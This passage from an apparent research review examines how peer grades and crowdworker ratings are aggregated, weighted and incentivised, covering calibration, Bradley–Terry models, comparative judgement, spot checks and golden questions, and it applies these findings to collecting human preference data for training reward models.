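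Weighting raters by their average score on the course's multiple-choice tests raised the mean's correlation with the instructor's marks from 0.52 to 0.74 and the median's from 0.46 to 0.77. Unlike classmates' grades, the tests reflect the instructor's view of what is correct.

These gains are surprisingly large for such a mild adjustment. Nearly two-thirds of the students averaged 70 or more on the tests, so most weights were similar. If raters with test averages of 60, 75 and 90 give an essay 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, weighting moves the mean only from 7.3 to 7.5. In Hamburg, Sajjadi and colleagues used exam grades to measure reliability, and their results were only marginally better than the model's and not significantly better than the mean. The philosophy result needs to be repeated in other courses before anyone relies on it.

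A calibration exercise measures marking skill directly. Students mark sample work that staff have already marked, and their later marks count for more if they came close to the staff marks. Paul and colleagues cite a system called LearnEval in which the correlation between peer and instructor marks rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after calibration. They also cite a result in which ten submissions marked by assistants were enough to get stable weights for 1,000 students.

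Calibration also gives students practice, so any improvement afterwards may come from the practice rather than the weights. In *Mechanical TA*, Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) found that calibration practice made students better reviewers in a course that simply took the median of three marks. Their system also separated students who reviewed independently from those supervised by teaching assistants.

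Calibration makes extra work for students, who must mark sample papers as well as real ones. But it can detect a rater who agrees with the class and is wrong, which weights based on agreement can't do because they rely on most raters being competent and honest.

### A fuller model in four classes

Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues combine most of these ideas in *Better Peer Grading Through Bayesian Inference* (2022). Their course on computing and society at the University of British Columbia had about 120 students, who wrote 11 weekly essays. Four or five classmates marked each essay from 0 to 5 on structure, evidence, subject matter and English. Assistants checked some of the essays, and the whole staff agreed on marks for 60 to 84 calibration essays per class. The model treats all these marks as coming from raters with different levels of noise, and gives the staff's agreed marks very high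 precision.

The new model extends Piech and colleagues' model by estimating how often each student marks without making an effort and by allowing for rounding. If an essay deserves 3.5, two excellent raters may see it as 3.4 and 3.6 and enter 3 and 4. If those marks were taken literally, the full-point difference would be counted as rater noise. If the essay deserves 3.0, the same raters both enter 3 and appear to have no noise. The new model therefore treats a mark of 3 as anything from 2.5 to 3.5.

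The researchers judged the versions by how well they predicted held-back marks in four runs of the course. Allowing for rounding and allowing for bias each helped every time. Linking a student's noise to their own grades, the idea behind PeerRank and one of Piech and colleagues' versions, never significantly improved predictions and made them significantly worse in two classes. Removing rounding or effort from the model changed final grades by only 0.05 to 0.15 points out of 5 on average.

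Paul and colleagues write that this model had lower errors than teaching assistants. The result comes from simulated classes, where the model's average error with four peer raters was 0.41 points and a typical assistant's was 0.48. The simulated students behaved exactly as the model assumes, so this shows what the method could do in ideal conditions. Paul and colleagues also cite Walsh's finding that PeerRank tolerates a 25% bias, which comes from a simulation too.

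The simulations are more useful for showing where the remaining error comes from. Running the course for more weeks gave the model much better estimates of the raters but hardly improved the grades. Adding raters to each essay reduced the average error from 0.52 with one rater to 0.41 with four and less than 0.2 with 32. Four noisy marks give limited information about an essay, even when the estimates of the raters are good.

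Students also have to accept the corrected grades. If three raters with a bias of +10 each give an essay 80, 85 and 90, the corrected grade is 75, lower than any mark the student received. Zarkoob and colleagues' students found such grades confusing and unfair. The researchers therefore added a step that turns the model's estimate into a rounded weighted average of the marks, keeping each rater's weight close to the model's. The step also drops raters whose weight would be very small, because students dislike having a poor review count at all. This changed only 3% to 6% of the grades.

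### Labels instead of scores

The same idea works when raters choose categories, such as whether an AI answer is safe or unsafe. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how often each rater chooses each label, given the true label. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating these rates, as Piech and colleagues' model does with scores and biases.

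Suppose that half of all answers are safe. Rater A is lenient and labels 90% of safe answers and 60% of unsafe answers as safe. Rater B labels 80% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe answers as safe. If A labels an answer safe and B labels it unsafe, a vote is tied. But this pattern occurs for 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of safe answers and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of unsafe ones, so the answer has a 75% chance of being unsafe.

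The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. If A and B tend to misjudge the same answers, the method will overstate the certainty of its result.

### When a complex rule earns its cost

For an ordinary class, it is hard to improve on the mean of four to six marks, or the median if outliers are common. Correcting for bias is worthwhile when raters differ a lot in severity and each rater's severity is steady. In Piech and colleagues' data, a rater's estimated biases on consecutive assignments correlated at only 0.33. If bias makes up less than 20% of the error variance, adding a fifth rater to four reduces error more than perfect bias correction would, and is much easier to explain to students.

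Weighting raters by their noise can improve scores more if their noise levels differ enough. If two of four raters have four times the noise variance of the other two, ideal weights reduce the typical error by 20% compared with equal weights. But estimating these weights requires more marks per rater than a teacher usually gets from one assignment.

When developers ask raters to choose between two AI outputs, correcting for severity doesn't help, because a rater's severity doesn't affect the choice. Estimating each rater's noise is more promising, since each rater makes many judgements, but it requires several people to judge the same outputs or an expert to judge some of them. Otherwise, a developer can't tell a careless rater from one who happened to get difficult comparisons.

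Expert-marked items are also the safer basis for weights when the raters differ in expertise. Suppose four crowdworkers and one specialist judge the same medical answers, and the crowdworkers all miss errors that the specialist notices. A rule that weights raters by how much they agree with each other will give the specialist the lowest weight. If each rater's ordinary work included twenty answers with trusted expert marks, comparing the raters' scores with those marks could show that the specialist is the most reliable.

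## Rankings and pairwise comparisons instead of scores

Instead of giving marks, students can rank several essays by quality or choose the better of two. This removes the need to correct marks for strictness, because a strict rater and a lenient one can agree about which essay is better even if they would give it very different marks. Some researchers also argue that people compare more accurately than they score.

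### Removing strictness, and what replaces it

Suppose three essays deserve 80, 70 and 60, and three raters each read two of them. The raters differ in strictness but make no other errors.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved mark | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Rater 1 (10 points too generous) | 90 | 80 | – |
| Rater 2 (fair) | – | 70 | 60 |
| Rater 3 (25 points too severe) | 55 | – | 35 |
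| Mean mark | 72.5 | 75 | 47.5 |
| Borda count | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The severe rater read A but not B, so the mean puts B first. The Borda count, a method from voting theory, gives an item one point for every item that a rater places below it. A gets a point from each of its two raters, B gets one from Rater 2, and C gets none, so the count produces the correct order of A, B, C.

However, a teacher doesn't have to ask for rankings to get this benefit. A rater who gives two essays 90 and 80 has already ranked them, so the teacher can keep the order and ignore the numbers. Asking for rankings makes sense only if people rank more accurately or more quickly than they score.

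Rankings also depend on which essays a rater receives, since a good essay comes last if all the others are better. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, calculated the size of this effect when each student ranks six papers and each paper goes to six students. Even if every student ranks perfectly, the Borda count puts only 92% of pairs in the right order in a very large class. They proved that, with perfect graders, no other rule based on the six ranks each paper receives can do better.

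When graders make mistakes, other rules can beat the Borda count. In one simulation, the best rule placed a paper with five first places and one fifth place above a paper with five first places and one second place. This makes sense because a second place suggests that the grader had a better paper, while a lone fifth place is more likely to be a mistake. But with errors like those of real students, the Borda count was never more than 0.55 percentage points behind the best rule.

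### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models, gives each item a score, s. Its formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring of two items 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. If the scores are equal, each item has a 50% chance of being chosen. A computer finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 above C's, so the model predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. The model also allows for the strength of an item's opponents, which reduces the effect of chance pairings that influences the Borda count.

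A large gap means that raters consistently prefer one item, but not necessarily that it is much better. Suppose two medical answers differ only in a spelling mistake, and 95% of raters prefer the correct spelling. The gap is ln(95/5), or 2.9. If one of two other answers recommends a dangerous dose, but few raters notice and only 55% prefer the safe answer, the gap is 0.2. The spelling mistake therefore produces a much larger gap than the dangerous dose.

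### Whether people compare better than they score

Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*, tested this with crowdworkers on two simple tasks. In one, 100 workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or chose the older person in each pair. In the other, 50 workers either estimated how much of a box a circle filled or chose which of two circles filled more of its box. The researchers turned the numerical estimates into comparisons to measure both kinds of answer in the same way.

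| | Wrong when comparing directly | Wrong when working from estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Circles | 6.5% | 13.5%, plus ties on another 15.7% |

Comparing was clearly better, especially for the circles. But the workers could see both circles at once, whereas someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, so the advantage may be smaller for essays or may disappear.

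Shah and colleagues' other test used 7,242 peer marks from one assignment in Coursera's human–computer interaction course. They turned the marks into 16,310 comparisons, fitted the Bradley–Terry model to most of them and predicted the rest. The model was wrong 27.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the median mark. A version that gave more weight to students who did well themselves was wrong 24.2% of the time, about the same as the median.

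The students gave marks and the researchers then discarded the numbers, so this isn't a fair test of asking students for comparisons. It does show that the numbers contained useful information when each submission had only about four marks. The test also measured how well each method predicted other students' opinions and involved no experts.

### Rankings in real courses

*Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) compared peer grading with staff grades in a Cornell course. About 170 students worked on 44 group projects and marked each other's posters and reports out of 10. The researchers compared methods that used these marks with ordinal methods, which used only the order the marks implied.

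On the posters, no method was significantly worse than any other. On the reports, some ordinal methods beat a version of Piech and colleagues' model, but the plain average also did surprisingly well. Most methods ordered 20% to 30% of pairs differently from the staff's final grades, while two teaching assistants disagreed about the order of 34% of pairs of reports.

The ordinal methods were better at finding careless raters. When the researchers added ten artificial students who marked at random, the best methods placed all ten among the 20 least reliable markers of posters. For the reports, where each student had marked fewer pieces, they identified 70% to 80% of the artificial students.

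With only 44 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy between marks and rankings. It also had far more peer marks than a typical class would, with about 13 for each report and 24 for each poster.

Sajjadi and colleagues applied ordinal methods to the order implied by students' marks in the Hamburg algorithms course, where each submission had about six peer marks. All of these methods matched the assistants' ranking less well than the mean of the same marks did. A student who marks two submissions provides two numbers but only one comparison. When students marked five submissions each, which gives ten comparisons per student, the ordinal methods improved substantially.

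On artificial data, nearly all the ordinal methods had beaten the mean. Larger simulated rater biases made the mean perform worse but hardly affected the rankings. The real students in Hamburg differed little in strictness, so rankings had little bias to remove.

For two exercises, the Hamburg students ranked five submissions instead of marking them. The results were poor whichever method the researchers used, and the Borda count did at least as well as the more complex models. Many students said they put in less effort than when marking, because they could produce a ranking quickly. The exercises may also have been harder to judge, and there were no marks on them for comparison. If ranking is easier, students may use the time saved to compare more papers, or they may finish sooner.

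Caragiannis and colleagues measured how accurately students rank exam papers when there is a definite right order. They wrote several answers to each of three exam questions, ranging from excellent to blank, and combined them into 1,536 imaginary papers. Each of 136 students on a computational complexity course in Greece then ranked six of these papers for a bonus grade. The students put the best paper first 46% of the time and the worst paper last 52% of the time, but they put the third- and fourth-best papers in the right place only about a quarter of the time.

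In a simulated class of 10,000 students who made errors like these, the Borda count put about 80% of pairs in the right order. This is better than the 72% implied by the average correlation between peer and teacher marks, but the task was easier because the researchers had chosen papers so that a better one was never worse on any question. Students therefore never had to weigh a strength against a weakness. The simulation also assumed students make mistakes independently, but in Hamburg many students missed the same flaw.

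### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a computer uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn their choices into scores. Advocates have reported very high reliability, such as 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012, *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*).

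That study used adaptive pairing, in which the software tends to pair essays with similar scores so far, because you learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. But adaptive pairing can turn luck into apparent differences in quality. Suppose judges choose at random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons is then paired with other lucky winners, and the model raises its score further for beating apparently strong opponents. It rarely meets the unlucky losers, so nothing corrects the mistake. The scores spread out, and the usual reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

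Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random choices. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found similar inflation with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing but 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores followed the principal examiner's marks slightly more closely than the adaptive scores did.

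According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company has since made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, has stopped investigating its own adaptive method. The 0.97 figure is therefore not good evidence that comparing is more reliable than marking. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend requiring a reported reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

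Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether comparing essays improves the judgements themselves. They used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Sixteen examiners had compared randomly chosen pairs, and 17 other examiners had given every essay an ordinary mark. For each comparison, Benton and Gallacher took the marks one of the ordinary markers had given the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner.

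Scores from these reconstructed comparisons predicted pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from real comparisons. So asking examiners to compare essays didn't make their judgements noticeably better. Comparative judgement predicted those results better than a single ordinary mark, but almost half the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the marks for each examiner's average and spread. Most of the rest probably came from having more people judge each essay.

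Comparing took about 23 minutes of examiners' time per essay, since each comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, and each essay was in 13.4 comparisons on average. An ordinary mark took roughly seven minutes, by the examiners' own estimates. Three examiners could therefore have marked each essay in the time spent comparing it, so it is fairer to judge comparing against the mean of three marks than against a single mark.

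These were experienced examiners, and non-experts might benefit more from comparing because they have less idea what a 6 out of 10 looks like. The crowdworkers' results fit this explanation, but nobody in these studies tested it on work that takes expertise to judge.

### Reward models and mixed groups of raters

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters judge the same underlying quality with some random error, but specialists and non-experts may have different criteria. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a developer pools choices from such raters, the fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count. Here, an output's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other outputs.

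Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every output faces the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the output with more actual wins must have the higher score, whoever the wins came from.

This does no harm if raters differ only through random errors of the same kind on every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the outputs are then ranked by their average value to raters. It causes problems when some raters see a fault that others miss.

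Suppose a fifth of the raters are experts. Answer A is polished but has a serious error that only the experts notice, and answer B is plain but correct. The non-experts all choose A and the experts all choose B. A wins 80% of the time, so the model scores it 1.4 above B.

Averaging numerical scores could give a different result from counting pairwise choices. Suppose 80% of raters are non-experts who each score A one point higher than B, and 20% are experts who each score B six points higher than A. A wins 80% of the comparisons, but B's average score is higher by 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.4 points. A choice doesn't record how strongly the rater feels, so an expert's serious objection counts the same as a non-expert's mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the order of the average values.

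Under the Borda count, the experts' preference can win over the majority's, depending on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds four more answers, which the non-experts rank below both A and B, and the experts rank below B but above A. A still wins 80% of its comparisons, an average of 4.0 wins against five opponents. B beats A only 20% of the time but always beats the other four, for an average of 4.2. The model now prefers B, although 80% of raters still prefer A.

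The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each output. Real reward models are usually trained on only a few answers to each prompt and must generalise across prompts, so they may not follow the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained real reward models on a public Anthropic dataset that mixes two criteria. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

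| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the pooled data was much worse at avoiding harm than one trained on the harmlessness judgements alone. Something similar could happen if a developer mixed experts' judgements of accuracy with non-experts' judgements of style, though this experiment didn't test that.

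To address this, the researchers had the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range where the criteria conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4% in the best version, while agreement about helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. This method can identify answers that raters judge differently, but not which raters are right. A developer who records which raters are specialists can also, for example, fit a separate model to the specialists' choices.

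### When both answers are bad

A choice between two outputs doesn't show whether either is any good. A rater who has to choose between two wrong proofs will pick one, and the data will look the same as if both proofs had been right. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation because it uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning and can't serve as a pass mark.

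*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected the information that a forced choice leaves out. Twenty people in Malaysia judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues, many of them matters of values. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For 21 prompts only one was, and for one prompt none were. If the raters had only picked a favourite, these cases would have been hard to tell apart.

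Bad answers to technical questions may be more common than in this study, particularly when the question is too hard for the model. A non-expert may also not realise that both answers are wrong. Developers can capture some of the information that a choice alone leaves out by letting raters reject both answers, as NVIDIA did, or by also asking for a score.

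## Effort and incentives

A rater may give an inaccurate mark because they know too little, didn't try, or want a particular result. Training helps raters who know too little, rewards help when raters aren't trying, and raters with a stake in the result should mark other work. In the Hamburg algorithms course, few students seemed to mark at random but many missed the same flaws, so rewarding effort would probably have helped little. In other courses, students gave full marks to work with obvious flaws.

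### Why students mark badly

Careful marking takes time that students could spend on their own homework. If the teacher grades on a curve, students also gain by marking rivals down. They may be generous to friends or to people like themselves. Piech and colleagues mention a "patriotic grading effect" in their online design course, where students favoured compatriots. Hiding names makes it harder to help friends and hurt rivals, but it doesn't reduce the time marking takes.

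*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students who each marked five submissions for every homework assignment. Part of a student's grade depended on how close their marks were to their classmates'. The early assignments were easy, and much of the work deserved full marks. Later, more and more students gave full marks to everything, and by the 13th assignment 60% did. Students who still marked honestly lost marks for disagreeing with the majority, so they had a reason to join in. That share fell when the instructor announced a penalty, then rose again because the penalty didn't work.

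### Rewards and how students get around them

Giving full marks to everything earns a good consistency grade only if many classmates do the same. But a student can earn one alone by giving every paper the class average. In the earlier example, the papers' quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and a rater's error has one of 1.4. If five classmates also mark each paper, a careful student's marks will typically be 1.5 points from the average of those five marks. A student who gives every paper the class average will typically be only 1.2 points away, and so will look more accurate without reading anything.

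This happens whenever raters' errors are larger than the differences between papers, that is, when single-rater reliability is below 0.5, as it was in all of Cho and colleagues' undergraduate courses. Their SWoRD software partly protects against this by also checking whether a student puts the papers in a similar order to classmates, since a student who gives every paper the same mark hasn't put them in any order.

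Some systems ask students to rate the reviews they receive. Students may then reward generous marks instead of helpful comments, as happened in an early version of SWoRD. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) points out that a whole class can also avoid work by praising each other's reviews.

When students can appeal peer marks, harsh reviewers risk a teaching assistant's scrutiny but generous ones don't, because students appeal when they think a mark is too low. Appeals also miss some careless reviews. If the final grade is the median, one absurd mark may not change it, so the student has no reason to appeal. Mechanical TA 2, a peer-grading system from the University of British Columbia, therefore lets students report a bad review even when it hasn't affected their grade.

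Spot checks are harder to game. An assistant marks a random sample of the work and compares the students' marks with the assistant's, and students don't know which pieces the assistant will choose. Students can still guess the mark if most of the work is of similar quality, because the usual mark will be close to the assistant's. De Alfaro and colleagues saw this in practice. A narrow spread of quality therefore weakens the incentive to read carefully, as well as lowering reliability.

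De Alfaro and colleagues' peer-grading tool, CrowdGrader, later let instructors and assistants mark some submissions and scored student reviewers against those marks. The share of students who gave full marks to everything they reviewed was 24.3% before the change and 11.3% in the 31 assignments that used the new option. Instructors who used the option may also have run their courses differently in other ways, which could explain part of the drop. When instructors checked students' top marks, their own marks were within 10% in 73.3% of cases, so about a quarter of the top marks were still clearly too high. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that unjustified top marks had effectively ceased.

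### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports match other raters' reports, so it needs no expert. The simplest version pays for agreement.

Suppose two raters each label essays "good" or "bad", and half the essays are good. A rater who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, and reading costs them effort worth 10p. Each earns £1 when their labels match. If both read carefully, they are both right on 64% of essays and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. Someone who writes "good" every time matches a careful partner only half the time. After subtracting the cost of effort, a rater earns:

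| | Partner reads carefully | Partner always writes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 58p | 40p |
| Always write "good" | 50p | 100p |

A rater does best to read carefully if their partner does, and to always write "good" if their partner does that. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither rater can gain by changing alone. The second is an uninformative equilibrium, because the labels don't depend on the essays, but it gives the raters a far higher payoff.

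Newer schemes pay two raters for how often they agree on the same essay, minus how often they would agree on different essays. Two raters who always write "good" agree equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. Two careful readers earn 68p − 50p = 18p before the cost of effort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this doesn't solve the problem. Raters can see an essay's length or spelling at a glance. If both raters label long essays "good" and half the essays are long, their labels always match on the same essay and match on different essays half the time, so they earn 50p each without reading. Gao and colleagues prove that any scheme based only on the raters' reports, without advance information about how careful reports would be distributed, has this weakness in some settings, because it can't distinguish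 agreement about quality from agreement about something easier to observe.

### Why spot checks alone can do better

Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted marker check some of the work and paying raters a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose a rater earns £1 for matching the marker on a checked essay. Careful reading matches the marker 80% of the time, while judging by length matches 50% of the time if length has nothing to do with quality. Reading therefore adds 30p to the expected pay for a checked essay. If reading costs the rater 10p, it pays when the marker checks more than a third of the essays, whatever other raters do.

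Paying for agreement on the unchecked essays can increase the number of checks needed. If your partner judges by length, you lose 50p on every unchecked essay when you start reading carefully, so the assistant must check more than 75% of the essays before you gain by changing. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural assumptions, none of the peer-prediction schemes they examined lowers the number of checks needed.

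The proof assumes that rewards cost nothing, which is roughly true of course marks but not of money. It also assumes that careful reading predicts the trusted mark better than an easy cue such as length, by enough to justify the effort. If length matched the assistant's label 70% of the time, reading would add only 10p. That would barely be worth the effort even if the assistant checked everything, so a larger reward would be needed. In some experiments on peer prediction, people reported honestly, but in another they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

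Spot checks take staff time. De Alfaro and colleagues estimate that an instructor with 100 students, each doing five reviews of five minutes, needs to mark at least 13 submissions under their scheme, which compares unchecked students with classmates. On the same assumptions, giving unchecked students a flat mark would lower the necessary chance of a check from 50% to 25%, and six submissions would be enough. The work still grows with the class, so for very large courses they suggest a hierarchy in which the instructor checks a few students, whose marks are then used to check others.

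### Recognising low effort

Mechanical TA 2 leaves rewards for agreement off by default because of Gao and colleagues' argument. New students start in a supervised pool, where an assistant marks everything and only the assistant's mark counts. Students leave the pool by marking well, either on real work or on practice essays with known marks. In a course with 117 students, about 40% had left by the first assignment and 80% by the second. The share then stayed near 80%, as spot checks, appeals and reports of bad reviews sent some students back. Assistants wrote 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions, which took a lot of staff time.

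Zarkoob and colleagues' statistical model for the same course assumes that students who aren't trying mostly report a mark near the class average and occasionally choose one at random. In simulations, its estimates of students' effort correlated only 0.3 with the true values after one week, rising to 0.7 with more data. Its estimates of how noisy each student's marking was were more accurate, with the correlation rising from 0.6 to 0.9. Effort is hard to detect because, on a scale from 0 to 5, many careful marks are exactly the class average.

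Given this uncertainty, the course gave students the highest grade for marking that was consistent with the model's estimates, but assigned extra practice to anyone who might be weak. Accounting for low effort significantly improved the model's predictions in the first two classes but not in the next two, where staff had done more to discourage it.

Piech and colleagues found that students who marked very quickly were unreliable and slightly too generous. The most consistent markers took around 20 minutes on most assignments, and those who took much longer were significantly less consistent. Slow markers may have been struggling to understand the work, so they may need help, while fast ones need an incentive. Because the students chose how long to spend, the result doesn't show that making fast markers spend 20 minutes would improve their marks. Markers could also meet a minimum time by leaving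 the page open.

### Paid raters

Paid raters have no grade at stake. If they earn a fixed sum per item, halving the time they spend on each item doubles their hourly income. Hourly pay removes this reason to rush but gives them little reason to concentrate.

Platforms often screen workers by approval rate, the share of their past tasks that employers accepted. Approval rate is a weak test if employers rarely notice bad work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited only people with approval rates above 98%, yet estimate that over 80% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI to write survey answers. Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on one line, catch people who aren't reading, but a language model can pass them.

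Golden questions are items with known answers that a company hides among the ordinary ones, paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answers must be highly certain and that the questions must look like the rest of the work. In experiments on the crowdwork platform Prolific, golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than ordinary attention checks did.

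Developers can use far more of these questions than a teacher can. Suppose a careful rater gets 85% of golden comparisons right and a careless one guesses. With five questions and a pass mark of four, the guesser passes 19% of the time and the careful rater 84%. Using 20 questions and a pass mark of 15 cuts the guesser's pass rate to 2% and raises the careful rater's to 93%.

A pass mark still leaves room for partial effort, since someone who reads half of the comparisons and guesses the rest would pass the 20-question test about a third of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single bonus for passing with pay that rises steadily with the score. If raters can vary their effort continuously, steadily rising pay approaches the ideal result faster as the number of checks grows. This result is theoretical, but it makes sense because a rater who is sure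 to pass or sure to fail gains nothing from a bit more care under a single bonus.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also point out that checking raters against an expert works poorly when tastes legitimately differ, so they propose testing whether raters make the same choice when they see a pair again. Suppose careful raters agree with an expert on 65% of comparisons and repeat their own choices 90% of the time, while guessers score 50% on both tests. The repeat test separates the two groups by 40 points instead of 15, so it needs about a seventh as many items.

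But people may be less consistent than that. In the study that repeated comparisons after three days, they reversed about a third of their choices, which would remove nearly all of this advantage. A rater who always picks the longer answer would also get a perfect score on the repeat test.

### Raters who ask an AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that about 30% of workers used one, and that requests not to do so and technical obstacles roughly halved that share. However, workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

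Xu and Malkin's survey from the summer of 2025 shows how much the platform matters. They estimate AI use at under 10% on Prolific, and asking people there not to use AI brought it to zero in a sample of 50. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from behaviour such as pasting, and their estimates predate widely available AI agents that can fill in a survey by themselves.

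All three studies concern written answers, so they don't show how often raters use AI to choose between two outputs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. AI use would be harder to detect when raters only click "Response 1 is better", because speed would be the only one of these two signs left. Asking for a written reason, as NVIDIA did, gives a developer more to examine.

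Raters can also adopt an AI's opinion without copying it blindly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers showed some of the 410 crowdworkers an AI's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. AI models tested against these labels scored much higher on some categories than when tested against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

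If a company pays raters for agreeing with each other, they can agree without doing the work by copying a chatbot's answers, much as they could by relying on an essay's length in Gao and colleagues' argument. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They have an AI label the items, then compare raters only on items that the AI gave the same label, such as "harmful". Within that group, a rater scores well by agreeing with other people more often about the same item than about different items. Someone who copies the AI calls every item in the group harmful, so they agree with others equally often in both cases and score about zero.

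The method detected simulated cheats in two real sets of labels more robustly than the others compared. It works less well if raters consult a different model from the company's, or if they combine the AI's answers with their own in more complex ways. It also gives no credit to a careful rater whose honest judgements happen to match the AI's.

### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Even raters who make an honest effort may have no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and a chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a similar request worded differently.

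In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Random noise alone shouldn't push ratings in one direction. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that traits such as age or politics barely predict it. Better screening would therefore not easily remove it.

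But the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. The scale stops at 100, so a rater who rates nearly everything extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Keeping the consistent raters may partly mean keeping the strict ones, much as the most generous students in the biology course looked the most reliable. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering improves a reward model, but their results show that the choice of raters can decide many verdicts, and that an attention check isn't enough to justify that choice.

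### Which classroom devices suit paid raters

Appeals and authors' ratings depend on someone who did the work and cares about its mark, so they have no equivalent when a chatbot wrote the answer. They are also less necessary with paid raters, who aren't judging the work of friends or rivals. Raters who must choose one of two answers also can't mark both too generously.

Companies that pay raters can easily adopt the classroom practice of rewarding agreement, since they can drop raters who often disagree with the rest without hiring any experts. But these rewards are probably more harmful with paid raters than in a classroom. Students have some reason to read carefully whatever the reward, because they learn from it, while paid raters don't have that reason and can agree by choosing the longer answer or asking the same chatbot. A specialist who notices an error that everyone else missed would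 also lose money for disagreeing with them.

Of the methods used in classes, spot checks transfer best to paid raters. Students respond to them because marking well affects their own grade, and a bonus or the prospect of more work can motivate paid raters in the same way. A supervised period at the start may be even more worthwhile for paid raters than for students, because a rater who passes it may go on to make hundreds of judgements.

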